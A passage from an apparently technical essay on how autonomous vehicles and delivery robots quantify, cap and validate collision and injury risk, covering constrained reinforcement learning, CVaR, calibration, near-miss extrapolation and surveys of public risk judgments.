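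*C<sub>t</sub>* is the risk cost at step *t*, and the discount factor *γ* gives later steps less weight. The algorithm turns this into a trade-off with an adjustable weight *λ*:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\bigl[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(D(\pi)-\eta)\bigr]$$

The engineer chooses the cap, and training finds the corresponding weight, *λ*, by raising it while the cost is above the cap and lowering it once the cost is below. A higher *λ* makes risk count more relative to reward.

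Danger is rare in recorded traffic, so the risk cost is usually close to zero and the software gets few chances to learn from it. Li and Okhrin therefore store past moments and more often replay those where the software's prediction of the reward or the cost was far off. The larger of the two errors gets more weight in setting a moment's priority. For example, suppose the reward error is 0.5 in both an ordinary moment and a near miss, but the cost error is 0.1 in the ordinary moment and 2.5 in the near miss. The priorities are 0.43 and 2.17, so the software replays the near miss up to five times as often. A correction then reduces the effect of each replay, so that the software doesn't learn to treat near misses as common.

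Li and Okhrin trained their agents in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six American cities, and tested them on 75 others. One baseline had no risk cost at all. Another had no cap and simply subtracted the risk cost from the reward. Two more were versions of EthicAR, one without the prioritised replay and one without the memory network that processes earlier observations. They also trained a selfish EthicAR, whose cost included only the risk to the ego vehicle. These are some of the average risks in the test:

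| Agent | Cap | Risk to others | Risk to ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | none | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from reward | none | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Ethical, without memory | 0.6 | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Ethical, without prioritised replay | 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.025 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.044 |
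| EthicAR, ethical | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

With the strictest cap, the ethical version of EthicAR reduced the risk to others by 82% compared with the agent without a risk cost. In one scenario, the controlled vehicle had the right of way over a car turning onto its road. The agent without a risk cost and the version of EthicAR without prioritised replay both hit the turning car, while EthicAR let it go first.

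Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the ego vehicle, because the ethical version had the lower ego risk at caps of 0.6 and 0.75. But the selfish version had the lower ego risk at a cap of 1.0. Stricter caps reduced the risk to others in the ethical version. In the selfish version, that risk rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099 as the caps tightened, although Li and Okhrin report a reduction in both versions. The results also don't establish that a cap works better than subtracting the cost from the reward, because a heavier weight on the subtracted cost might have reduced the risk just as much.

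Li and Okhrin's published settings list only one injury curve, although Geisslinger and colleagues fitted a separate, higher one for pedestrians and cyclists. If EthicAR uses the same curve for everyone, it underestimates how badly pedestrians and cyclists would be hurt.

A cap of 0.6 also doesn't correspond to any number of injuries, because the cost adds up several weighted terms, one of which ignores probability. The finished agent chooses actions directly from what it observes, without checking them against the cap, so it can exceed the cap in a situation unlike those in training. Even in training, the cap applies only to the average cost. An agent with a cost of 6 in one scenario out of ten and 0 in the others would meet it.

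### Averages, worst cases and tails

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask which summary of an uncertain cost a robot should act on. Most robots use the expected value or the worst case, but both have problems. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a car doesn't crash on average. A car that planned for the worst case could never drive, because it would have to avoid every possible crash.

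Two other summaries lie between these extremes. The *value at risk* (VaR) at 5% is the smallest cost that the robot has at most a 5% chance of exceeding. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5% is the average cost over the worst 5% of cases. The following table compares an action that has a 1% chance of a harm of 1 with one that has a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1:

| Summary | 1% chance of harm 1 | 10% chance of harm 0.1 |
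|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| VaR at 5% | 0 | 0.1 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 0.1 |

For the first action, the worst 5% of cases have an average harm of 0.2, because 1% have a harm of 1 and the other 4% have none. For the second, all of the worst 5% have a harm of 0.1. A robot that minimises CVaR therefore takes the second action. One that minimises VaR takes the first, because the severe harm is too rare to affect VaR. If the tail is widened to the worst 10% of cases, both actions have a CVaR of 0.1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either on that measure.

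Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms for choosing between such summaries. They imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, and ask what a sensible deposit would have to satisfy:

- Monotonicity: if one action costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that cost.
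- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two costs together is never more than the two separate deposits added up.
- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the joint deposit equals that sum.
- Law invariance: if two actions have the same probabilities of the same costs, they have the same deposit.

The expected cost, the worst case, CVaR, and any weighted average of CVaRs with different tail sizes are the only summaries that satisfy all six.

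Breaking an axiom can lead to strange choices. A common way to score risk in robotics is to add the variance of the penalties to their mean. Suppose one controller incurs a penalty of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance it meets, and another incurs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same cases. The first is never worse, but its score is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second. The robot chooses the second because its penalties vary less, and this choice violates monotonicity.

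VaR violates subadditivity, and a catastrophic outcome may not affect it at all. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, one action costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The alternative costs 1, 1.99 or 10 billion with the same probabilities. VaR at 30% is 2 for the first action and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimizes VaR would choose the second, despite its 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion.

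A limit on the probability of a collision, known as a *chance constraint*, has the same weakness because it treats all collisions alike. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares trajectories using several summaries and limits, including one equivalent to a chance constraint of 0.001. The ranking changes with the summary and the limit, and the paper concludes that no trajectory is best under all of them.

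The axioms come from finance, and some of them fit injuries less well than money. Suppose one action will certainly injure the cyclist, while another will injure either the cyclist or the pedestrian, with equal probability. The total harm is the same, so law invariance requires the same score, even though the second action gives each person a chance of escaping injury. Majumdar and Pavone justify subadditivity by saying that one robot can make up for another's failure, but a pedestrian's safety doesn't make up for a cyclist's injury. They also question whether the axiom applies to low-level control. A planner could account for who gets hurt by calculating the CVaR separately for each person and then applying a rule for dividing risk.

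### When the robot rejects a plan it would later accept

CVaR can also give conflicting verdicts on the same plan at different times. Suppose the delivery robot is approaching a corner and is equally likely to find a quiet street or a busy one. Its limit is 0.22 for the average harm over the worst two thirds of cases, and its plan could lead to these harms:

| What the robot finds | Equally likely harms | Average of the worst two thirds |
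|---|---|---|
| Busy street | 0.32, 0.10, 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Quiet street | 0.42, 0.02, 0 | 0.22 |
| Not yet known | all six | 0.23 |

Before it reaches the corner, the robot rejects the plan because the plan's score, 0.23, is above the limit. But it can already calculate that it would accept the plan in either street. The verdicts conflict because the calculation before the corner uses the worst four of the six harms, three of which are from the busy street, while the calculation for that street alone uses only two.

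Majumdar and Pavone call for *time consistency*, which rules out such conflicts. The robot can achieve it by working backwards, first calculating a value for each street and then the tail average of those values. Here the result is about 0.218, so the robot accepts the plan from the start. Majumdar and Pavone acknowledge that nested results are harder to interpret. Expected harm doesn't have this problem, because the average of the later averages is the overall average.

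### Setting the limit

For a single yes-or-no decision, the limit follows from how bad the two possible mistakes are. Suppose a robot must stop or continue, and missing a real danger is nine times as bad as stopping needlessly. If the probability of danger is *p*, continuing has an expected cost of 9*p* and stopping has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.1, so the robot should stop above that. More generally, if a miss is *k* times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is:

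$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

If missing a real danger is 9,999 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should stop when the probability of danger is above 1 in 10,000. This threshold assumes that stopping removes the danger, which may be false for a car with a truck close behind it.

The probability also has to be calibrated. If dangers are twice as common as the software estimates, a robot with a threshold of 10% continues until the true probability reaches 20%. A raw score, such as the text-based governor's, has to be converted to a probability first.

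A threshold that is reasonable for one decision can allow a lot of harm over many. If a robot always operates at a limit of 1 in 10,000 per manoeuvre, and the manoeuvres are independent, its chance of causing harm at least once in 1,000 manoeuvres is:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

To keep this chance below 1%, the limit would have to be about 1 in 100,000. The designers also have to specify what counts as one manoeuvre. An hour contains 1,800 two-second periods, and a car whose risk was at a limit of 1 in 10,000 in each of them would have a 16% chance of causing harm within the hour.

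A designer could instead give the robot a risk budget for the whole day. This would control the total risk, but the robot's treatment of one person would depend on whom it had met earlier. It might pass close to a pedestrian in the morning but keep well away from one in the evening, when the budget was almost used up.

### The robot that freezes

If the limit is too strict, the robot may find no acceptable way forward and stop, even where a person could easily get through. Geisslinger and colleagues give this *freezing robot problem* as the reason a vehicle must accept some risk of collision, citing Trautman and Krause's 2010 work on robots that move through dense crowds.

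Suppose the delivery robot is allowed to take only paths with a collision probability of at most 5%. Its best path passes three pedestrians, each with a 2% chance of a collision. The combined probability is 5.9%, so the robot waits, and if the pavement stays busy, it may wait for hours. Its estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the pedestrians won't react. If they would avoid three quarters of these collisions by stepping aside, the combined probability is only 1.5%, and the robot could go.

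Modelling people's reactions therefore lets a robot move without raising the limit. But if the model wrongly predicts that people will step aside, the robot could drive into them. The fallback that Geisslinger and colleagues use also prevents the planner from running out of options, though the action with the lowest risk may still be to stand still. That can be dangerous too, for instance in a cycle lane or on a motorway, so the planner should calculate the risk of standing still as it would for any other action.

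### How regulators state acceptable risk

Traffic law already sets risk limits indirectly. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a speed limit in a town reflects a judgment about how much danger is acceptable in exchange for faster traffic. They also quote a framework document from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which requires that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". This wording contains no number that a planner could use as *R*<sub>max</sub>.

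Manufacturers have to turn such wording into something they can test. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. They use a *positive risk balance*, which requires the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do. The requirement applies separately to injuries of any severity, to severe or fatal injuries and to deaths, and includes a safety factor *k<sub>s</sub>* greater than 1:

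$$k_s\,\lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}}$$

In the illustrative figures, human drivers have 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of 2, the system would have to stay below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The comparison leaves out crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent. It also uses averages, so a system could pass by injuring fewer people overall even if some group of road users suffered more harm than before.

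Werling and colleagues then divide the allowed rate among hazardous situations. For a car that cuts in ahead, the injury rate is the number of cut-ins per hour multiplied by the probabilities that the system fails to react properly, that the failure leads to a collision, and that the collision injures someone. Suppose cut-ins happen once an hour, half of the failures lead to a collision, and 1% of the collisions cause a severe injury. If the designers allot a tenth of the allowed rate to cut-ins, the system may fail in at most 1.5 of every million cut-ins.

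This calculation limits how often the system may fail, but not which manoeuvres it may choose. A single manoeuvre with a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe injury carries as much risk as the calculation allows for about 1,300 hours of driving. A planner with that limit per manoeuvre could meet the hourly rate only if it came close to the limit very rarely. Its designers would need simulations or fleet data to find out how often that happens.

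## Do the scores match what happens?

A risk limit of 1 in 10,000 protects people only if the manoeuvres the planner scores at 1 in 10,000 injure someone about that often. Researchers can check the early steps of the calculation, such as predicting where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, against thousands of recordings. But serious injuries are so rare that researchers usually have to check the injury estimates against a substitute, such as near misses or simulated crashes.

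### Measuring calibration

Suppose the delivery robot estimates, in ten encounters, the chance that a pedestrian will step into its path, and the delivery company records what happens. The numbers are invented:

| Encounter | Predicted chance | Stepped out? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 2 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 0.81 |
| 4 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| 5 | 10% | No | 0.01 |
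| 6 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 8 | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| 9 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 10 | 60% | No | 0.36 |

A *reliability diagram* groups similar predictions and plots how often the event happened against the predicted chance. The robot's diagram would have two points. Pedestrians stepped out in 20% of the encounters where the robot predicted a 10% chance, and in 40% of those where it predicted 60%. If the robot were perfectly calibrated, both points would lie on the diagonal. The gaps are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 15 percentage points.

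The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and here the score is 0.225. A robot that predicted 30% every time would have a calibration error of zero, since three of the ten pedestrians stepped out, but it couldn't tell a dangerous encounter from a harmless one, and its Brier score would be 0.210. If the company corrected the original predictions to 20% and 40%, the calibration error would again be zero, but the Brier score would fall to 0.200 because it also improves when predictions distinguish riskier encounters from safer ones.

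Ten encounters are far too few to test the 10% estimate. Even if it were exactly right, there would be a 41% chance that at least one pedestrian would step out in the first five.

Both measures can also hide large errors when the event is rare. If one pass in 10,000 ends in a collision, a robot that always predicts zero has a Brier score of 0.0001 and a calibration error of 0.01 percentage points, which both look excellent. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), which estimates collision probabilities for space debris, therefore compares predictions and frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of ten counts the same at any level of risk. It also reports the share of actual collisions that a method had given a probability of exactly zero. EthicAR's collision formula would probably do badly here, since it gives zero whenever the boxes at the expected positions don't overlap.

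### Predicted positions against recorded ones

Predictions of where people will go are the easiest part to check, because cameras record where they went. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) used two public collections of pedestrian recordings, ETH and UCY. Each neural network received 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds as a series of bell curves. If the curves were right, 39% of the true positions would fall within one standard deviation of the centre, 86% within two and 99% within three.

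On the ETH scene, only 67% of pedestrians' positions fell within two standard deviations of the predictions from a network called Social-LSTM, and 82% fell within three. The three-deviation region should have contained about 99% of positions, but pedestrians were outside it 18% of the time. This matters to a planner because the collision probability when passing a pedestrian at a wide distance comes entirely from the tails of the predicted distribution.

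Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which a network can satisfy by getting the centre right without learning a meaningful spread. They replaced it with one that also compares the errors, measured in standard deviations, with the pattern expected from a bell curve. The gap between predicted and actual coverage, averaged over 100 confidence levels and four scenes, fell from 12 to 7 percentage points. But about 10% of the positions on ETH were still outside the 99% region.

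The gaps are larger in places the network hasn't seen. For a newer network, DSTIGCN, the average gap was 11 points when training and test data came from the same scene and 20 points when the test scene was left out of training. The new objective reduced these to 6 and 15. The survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that predictors across the field often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in new ones, so a delivery robot would tend to be overconfident in a new district.

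Better calibration usually reduced collisions when a simulated robot had to cross the recorded crowds. The retrained network led to fewer collisions in 10 of the 16 combinations of network and scene, and more in 5. Some of these differences may be due to chance. In one combination, the collision rate rose from 9% to 16%, but that is only about three extra collisions in 44 test runs.

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) gives an example of how a poor prediction affects a plan. One predictor did not predict that a nearby road user might turn right, so the planner did not account for the possible collision and produced a jerky path. A better-calibrated predictor raised the probability of the turn as the road user approached the junction, and the planner kept clear.

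### Predicted collisions against simulated ones

Good position forecasts don't guarantee a good collision probability, which also depends on the robot's own position and on the formula. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, checked the collision probability itself while a simulated robot drove through a 40-metre corridor full of pedestrians. At each time step, they compared the predicted risk for the next moment with whether the robot and a pedestrian were in contact. They deliberately made the predicted spreads too narrow or too wide. These are the results for the most crowded scene:

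| Spread of pedestrians' positions | Spread of robot's position | Average predicted risk | Time steps in contact | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Too narrow | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% |
| Too narrow | Too wide | 0.04% | 5.3% | 47% |
| Too wide | Too narrow | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% |
| Too wide | Too wide | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% |

The prediction was too low in every row, by a factor of 2.6 to more than 100. ("Contact" here means that the centres were less than 0.8 m apart, so many contacts would be close passes rather than bumps.) The Brier score in the first row is 0.047, hardly better than the 0.048 a robot would get by always predicting zero. The problem is clearer in the log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, as it did for the text classifier. It was 1.04, whereas always predicting 4.8% would have given about 0.19.

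Exaggerating the uncertainty in predicted positions is not a reliable safety margin. Widening only the pedestrians' spread slowed the robot down, but when both spreads were too wide, it sped up again and completed fewer runs. Serfling and colleagues call this *probability dilution*. The predicted positions are spread so thinly that little probability remains where the robot is heading, as in the earlier example where a very uncertain prediction of a direct hit gave a collision probability of only 6%.

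The comparison covers only deliberately distorted settings, so it doesn't show that correct spreads would have made the predicted risk match the contacts. Serfling and colleagues say nobody had previously systematically compared predicted collision probabilities with collision rates for a robot acting on those predictions.

### What recalibration and conformal methods guarantee

Developers can correct a trained predictor without retraining it. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) sets aside 10% of its data and uses it to find one scaling factor for the predicted spread at each time step. It chooses the factors that make the recorded paths most probable and leaves the predicted centres unchanged. This takes little computation, but each factor applies to everyone. If the spread is too narrow for people about to turn and too wide for people walking straight, a single factor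 can't correct both.

*Conformal prediction* uses measured errors and doesn't need the bell curve. The developers measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions in a set of held-out cases, then choose a radius large enough to cover most of these errors. With 99 held-out cases and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th-smallest error. If this is 1.2 m, a circle of that radius around the next predicted position has at least a 95% chance of containing the pedestrian. A robot that keeps its whole body outside the circle, with an allowance for the pedestrian's width, has at most a 5% chance of touching her at that moment.

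The guarantee requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that it might just as well have been one of them. This fails if the robot moves to a different city, and it can fail if people walk differently because the robot is there. The guarantee also holds only on average across all cases. If 90% of pedestrians walk straight on and 10% turn, the circles could contain 99% of the first group and only 59% of the second and still reach 95% overall.

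Guaranteeing very small probabilities takes a lot of data. For 1 in 10,000, the developers would need at least 9,999 held-out cases, and with exactly that many, the radius would be the largest error among them. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also object that pedestrian data sets are often too small to divide, and that correcting the regions afterwards doesn't improve the underlying predictions.

### Why serious harm is hard to check

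If a fleet drives *n* kilometres without a serious injury, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper bound is the rate *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in ten million kilometres, the fleet has to drive about 30 million kilometres without a serious injury. At an average of 30 km/h, 100 vehicles working ten hours a day would need 1,000 days. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 47 million kilometres, and a major software update could make the earlier kilometres irrelevant.

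A fleet that only just meets the target would have a 95% chance of failing this test by injuring someone within 30 million kilometres. Even a fleet ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

Werling and colleagues call trying to prove a car's safety only by driving it the "approval trap". Proving that a car meets the illustrative BMW limit of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour this way would take 40 million hours. They propose testing the components separately and then calculating the risk of the whole system. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively, which gives estimated failure rates of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The chance that at least two sensors fail together is then about 1 in 90,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole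 system as a black box would take about 100,000 faultless stops.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray blinds two of them at once. The system would then fail ten times as often as estimated, and the 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of including no such encounter.

### Near misses

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so researchers often count them instead. The usual measure is the *time to collision*, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) points out that many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and that there is no agreed threshold for danger. According to the paper, near-miss measures are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

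*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) supports this distinction. It compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto in a recent month with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, after adjusting for factors such as road type and ramps. But the coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, ten times as much hard braking goes with 70% more crashes in Virginia and 5% more in California. A planner's designers could use hard braking to find dangerous roads, but a conversion from braking to crashes that works in one state could be badly wrong in another.

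### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

*Extreme value theory* tries to estimate the number of crashes without using crash records. It fits a curve to the most severe near misses and extends it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash. If *d* is the threshold below which an encounter counts as a near miss, the share of near misses that end in a crash is:

$$R=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

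The scale *σ* describes how far the near misses typically go below the threshold, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly the tail of the curve runs out. With an invented threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3 seconds, the result depends heavily on the shape:

| Shape *ξ* | Crashes per 1,000 near misses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7 |
| −0.1 | 1.0 |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With only 100 near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape would be about 0.09, so the data could hardly distinguish one row from the next. *Simulating the Unseen* makes the more general criticism that the method relies on strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify.

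The method has still had some success. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compared crash predictions from simulated traffic at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds with police records for 2021 to 2023. One simulator used hand-written driving rules, and the other used a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. The crash frequencies extrapolated from the trained model's near misses were in line with the records. The rule-based simulator's near misses gave no meaningful predictions, perhaps because nobody had tuned its driving behaviour to these junctions.

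Liu and colleagues also counted crashes in the trained simulation, but these counts predicted the number of real crashes poorly. They conclude that such models can reproduce near misses but not yet crashes, which hardly ever appear in the training data. This is a problem for anyone who tests a planner by counting simulated crashes, as nearly all developers of ethical planners do.

Five junctions are a small sample, and a wide range of predictions can agree with a small number of crashes. If a junction had six crashes in three years, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.7 to 4.4 crashes a year, and any prediction in that range would count as a match. The study covers only crashes between vehicles, so it provides no evidence about pedestrians.

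Automated vehicles could supply the near-miss data. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues have applied extreme value theory to sensor data from automated vehicles on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. This produces a statistical estimate of crash risk, which a planner couldn't use directly to compare two candidate trajectories.

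### Combining simulation with physical tests

*Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* simulates recorded crashes as if the car had the braking system, then updates the result with track tests of a prototype. Suppose the simulated system avoids 80 of 100 crashes, and the prototype passes all ten track tests. If each test counts as much as a simulated crash, the estimated chance of avoiding a crash rises from 80% to 82%. If each test counts ten times as much, it rises to 90%.

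The analysts have to choose this weight, and the track tests use dummies instead of people. Only crash records from after the system goes on sale can show whether the estimate was right, and collecting enough of them may take years.

### Injury curves and automated fleets

Researchers fitted the injury curves used by planners to crashes of human-driven cars. The curves may be less accurate for automated cars because they include only a few factors, and the others may differ. For example, a robotaxi may be empty or have its only passenger in the back, and it may brake earlier than a human driver would, which changes the mix of impacts. Because the same impact does the same harm to a pedestrian whoever is driving, a curve that included everything about the impact should work for both kinds of car.

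Crash reporting can differ too. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, use a curve that Saadé and colleagues fitted to a large set of real pedestrian accidents. For a vehicle speed *V* and a pedestrian of age *A*, the probability of a serious injury is:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,2.9893-0.0013V^2-0.0286A}}$$

At a speed of zero, this gives 14% for a 40-year-old and 33% for an 80-year-old, although a stationary car can hardly do that much harm. Unreported minor crashes probably explain part of the excess. An automated vehicle may record every touch, and a planner that used the curve for gentle contacts would greatly overestimate the harm.

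Gamerdinger and colleagues use the curve to grade how safely a car perceives its surroundings, converting the probabilities into severities between 0 and 1. They treat a probability of serious injury below 50% as predicting no harm to the pedestrian, even though a 49% probability means that 49 of every 100 people would be seriously injured. The resulting severity no longer corresponds to an injury rate that a hospital could check.

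Automated vehicles now have crash records of their own, but few of the crashes involve serious injuries. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,477 crashes that operators reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and June 2025. Nobody was injured in 1,336 of them, 109 involved at most a minor injury, and only 32 involved a moderate injury or worse. The automated vehicle was stopped or parked in 54% of the crashes, and 74 crashes involved a vulnerable road user.

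Researchers trained a model to predict the injury class, using added artificial examples of the rarer classes that they had screened for plausibility. The best version was right 87.4% of the time, but always predicting "no injury" would have been right more often. The model found 18% of the minor injuries and none of the moderate or worse ones. Its average accuracy over the three classes was 37.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

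Li and colleagues argue that researchers can't simply transfer general models of crash severity to automated vehicles, because the operating conditions and reporting rules differ. Those differences are a good reason for caution, but the study's results don't show that the existing curves are wrong. Its model has 14 predictors, which include the speed limit but not the impact speed, so it can't test a curve based on delta-v.

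Even if impact speeds were known, 32 cases would allow only a rough check. A curve that predicted between 22 and 45 injuries of this severity would be statistically compatible with the record. Testing pedestrians and cyclists separately would leave even fewer cases for each test.

### Grading a planner by its own score

A planner that minimises a score will do well on that score, even if the score has little to do with harm. For example, the 82% reduction in risk to others reported for EthicAR refers to estimated risk. Geisslinger and colleagues' risk values showed an advantage for other road users, but this largely disappeared when they also measured the harm in simulated crashes.

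Choosing the lowest score introduces a further error, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that 100 candidate trajectories all have a true risk of 1%, and that the planner's estimates vary around it independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 0.5%, so the planner chooses that trajectory and reports about half its true risk. Testing the estimates on all the candidates wouldn't reveal this error, so the test has to use the actions the planner chose.

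Forecasts can also be fitted to a test. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) takes a single predicted distribution and calculates which paths and confidences to submit for the best expected result on each benchmark measure. It recommends this as a way to train for calibration while still competing on existing benchmarks. A benchmark result can therefore improve through a better choice of what to submit, without any change in what the model predicts about people.

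The planner would have to record its predicted harm for each person before it acts, and independent testers would have to record what happened without using the planner's model. The software would have to stay the same throughout. The testers could then add up the predictions and compare the total with the number of injuries. If the predictions for cyclists added up to 10 serious injuries and 25 occurred, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. They would need to compare each group separately, because an overestimate for car passengers could hide an underestimate for cyclists.

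None of the planners described so far has had such a test with real injuries. The closest published comparisons are these:

| System | Compared with | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Geisslinger and colleagues' ethical planner | Harm in simulated crashes | Few crashes, and the other vehicles didn't react |
| Driving safety field | The moments when 24 drivers braked | No crashes or injuries |
| Serfling and colleagues' robot | Contacts with simulated pedestrians | Simulation only, and contact is not injury |
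| Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues' predictors | Recorded positions of real pedestrians | Tests the positions, not the collision probability or the harm |

A first real test could use an outcome more common than serious injury. The delivery company could have its robot predict the chance that a cyclist will brake hard or swerve as the robot passes, and have people who can't see the predictions label the video for whether the cyclist did. A few thousand passes might be enough to find a large error in the predictions, though the company still wouldn't know how often a swerve leads to a fall.

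## Do people's judgments agree with the scores?

Injury records can help correct a planner's probabilities, but they can't determine how much weight it should give to equality or to average risk. Researchers have therefore asked people how a vehicle should divide risk. Most respondents care about more than avoiding collisions, but their answers don't exactly match expected harm. Other researchers have asked how much danger people feel, which can differ a lot from the injury risk a planner computes.

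### Placing a car between two others

Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car travelling between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and moved the car left or right, in 99 steps, to where they thought it should drive. Participants knew that a collision was very unlikely, became more likely the closer the car came to either road user, and would kill everyone involved. Red bars showed the chance of hitting each road user. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle.

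A planner that only avoided collisions would keep the self-driving car in the middle. On average, participants also kept it there when each neighbouring car had one passenger, but they moved it away from a neighbour that had more passengers than the other. If the self-driving car was empty and the emptier neighbour had one passenger, the fitted shift was 2.17 steps for each extra passenger in the fuller one, or about 9 steps when the fuller one had five.

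Whether a shift of 9 steps minimises expected deaths depends on how quickly the danger falls with distance. Assume that the chance of hitting a neighbour halves with every *h* steps of extra distance. Expected deaths are lowest when hitting the car with five passengers is a fifth as likely as hitting the car with one. Each step away from one car is also a step towards the other, so the best shift is:

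$$s=\frac{h}{2}\log_2 5\approx 1.16\,h$$

If the chance halves every 7.5 steps, the best shift is about 9 steps, as in the survey. But if it halves every 20 steps, the best shift is 23, and the participants moved the car far too little. They had to judge how quickly the chance falls from the red bars, so the experiment shows that people take the number of possible deaths into account, but not that they weigh it as an expected-harm score would. The average could also come from a minority who moved the car a long way and a majority who left it near the middle.

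Participants who imagined sitting in the self-driving car still moved it away from the position safest for themselves, by 1.62 steps per extra passenger. The difference from the empty car wasn't significant, but its standard error was 0.81 steps, so there could still be a substantial one. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92% correctly answered that the middle was safest for them, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result.

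Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the "social dilemma" of automated vehicles, found in 2016 surveys about crashes in which someone was certain to die. Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a greater number of pedestrians, but they didn't want to buy one. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the German participants decided where the car *should* drive, not which car they would buy. Even in the 2016 surveys, people approved of the sacrifice when they imagined themselves on board, though less strongly. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating their experiment with real money, which participants would lose whenever "their" car crashed.

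The German participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference may be due to chance (*p* = 0.088). Every collision in the experiment was fatal, so the cyclist's greater vulnerability can't be the reason. One possible justification is that cyclists put other people in less danger, which is also why Geisslinger assigns a little responsibility to everyone in a motor vehicle. However, Krügel and Uhl surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries for *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025) and found no country where people favored cyclists more than their vulnerability would explain.

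### Five road workers or one

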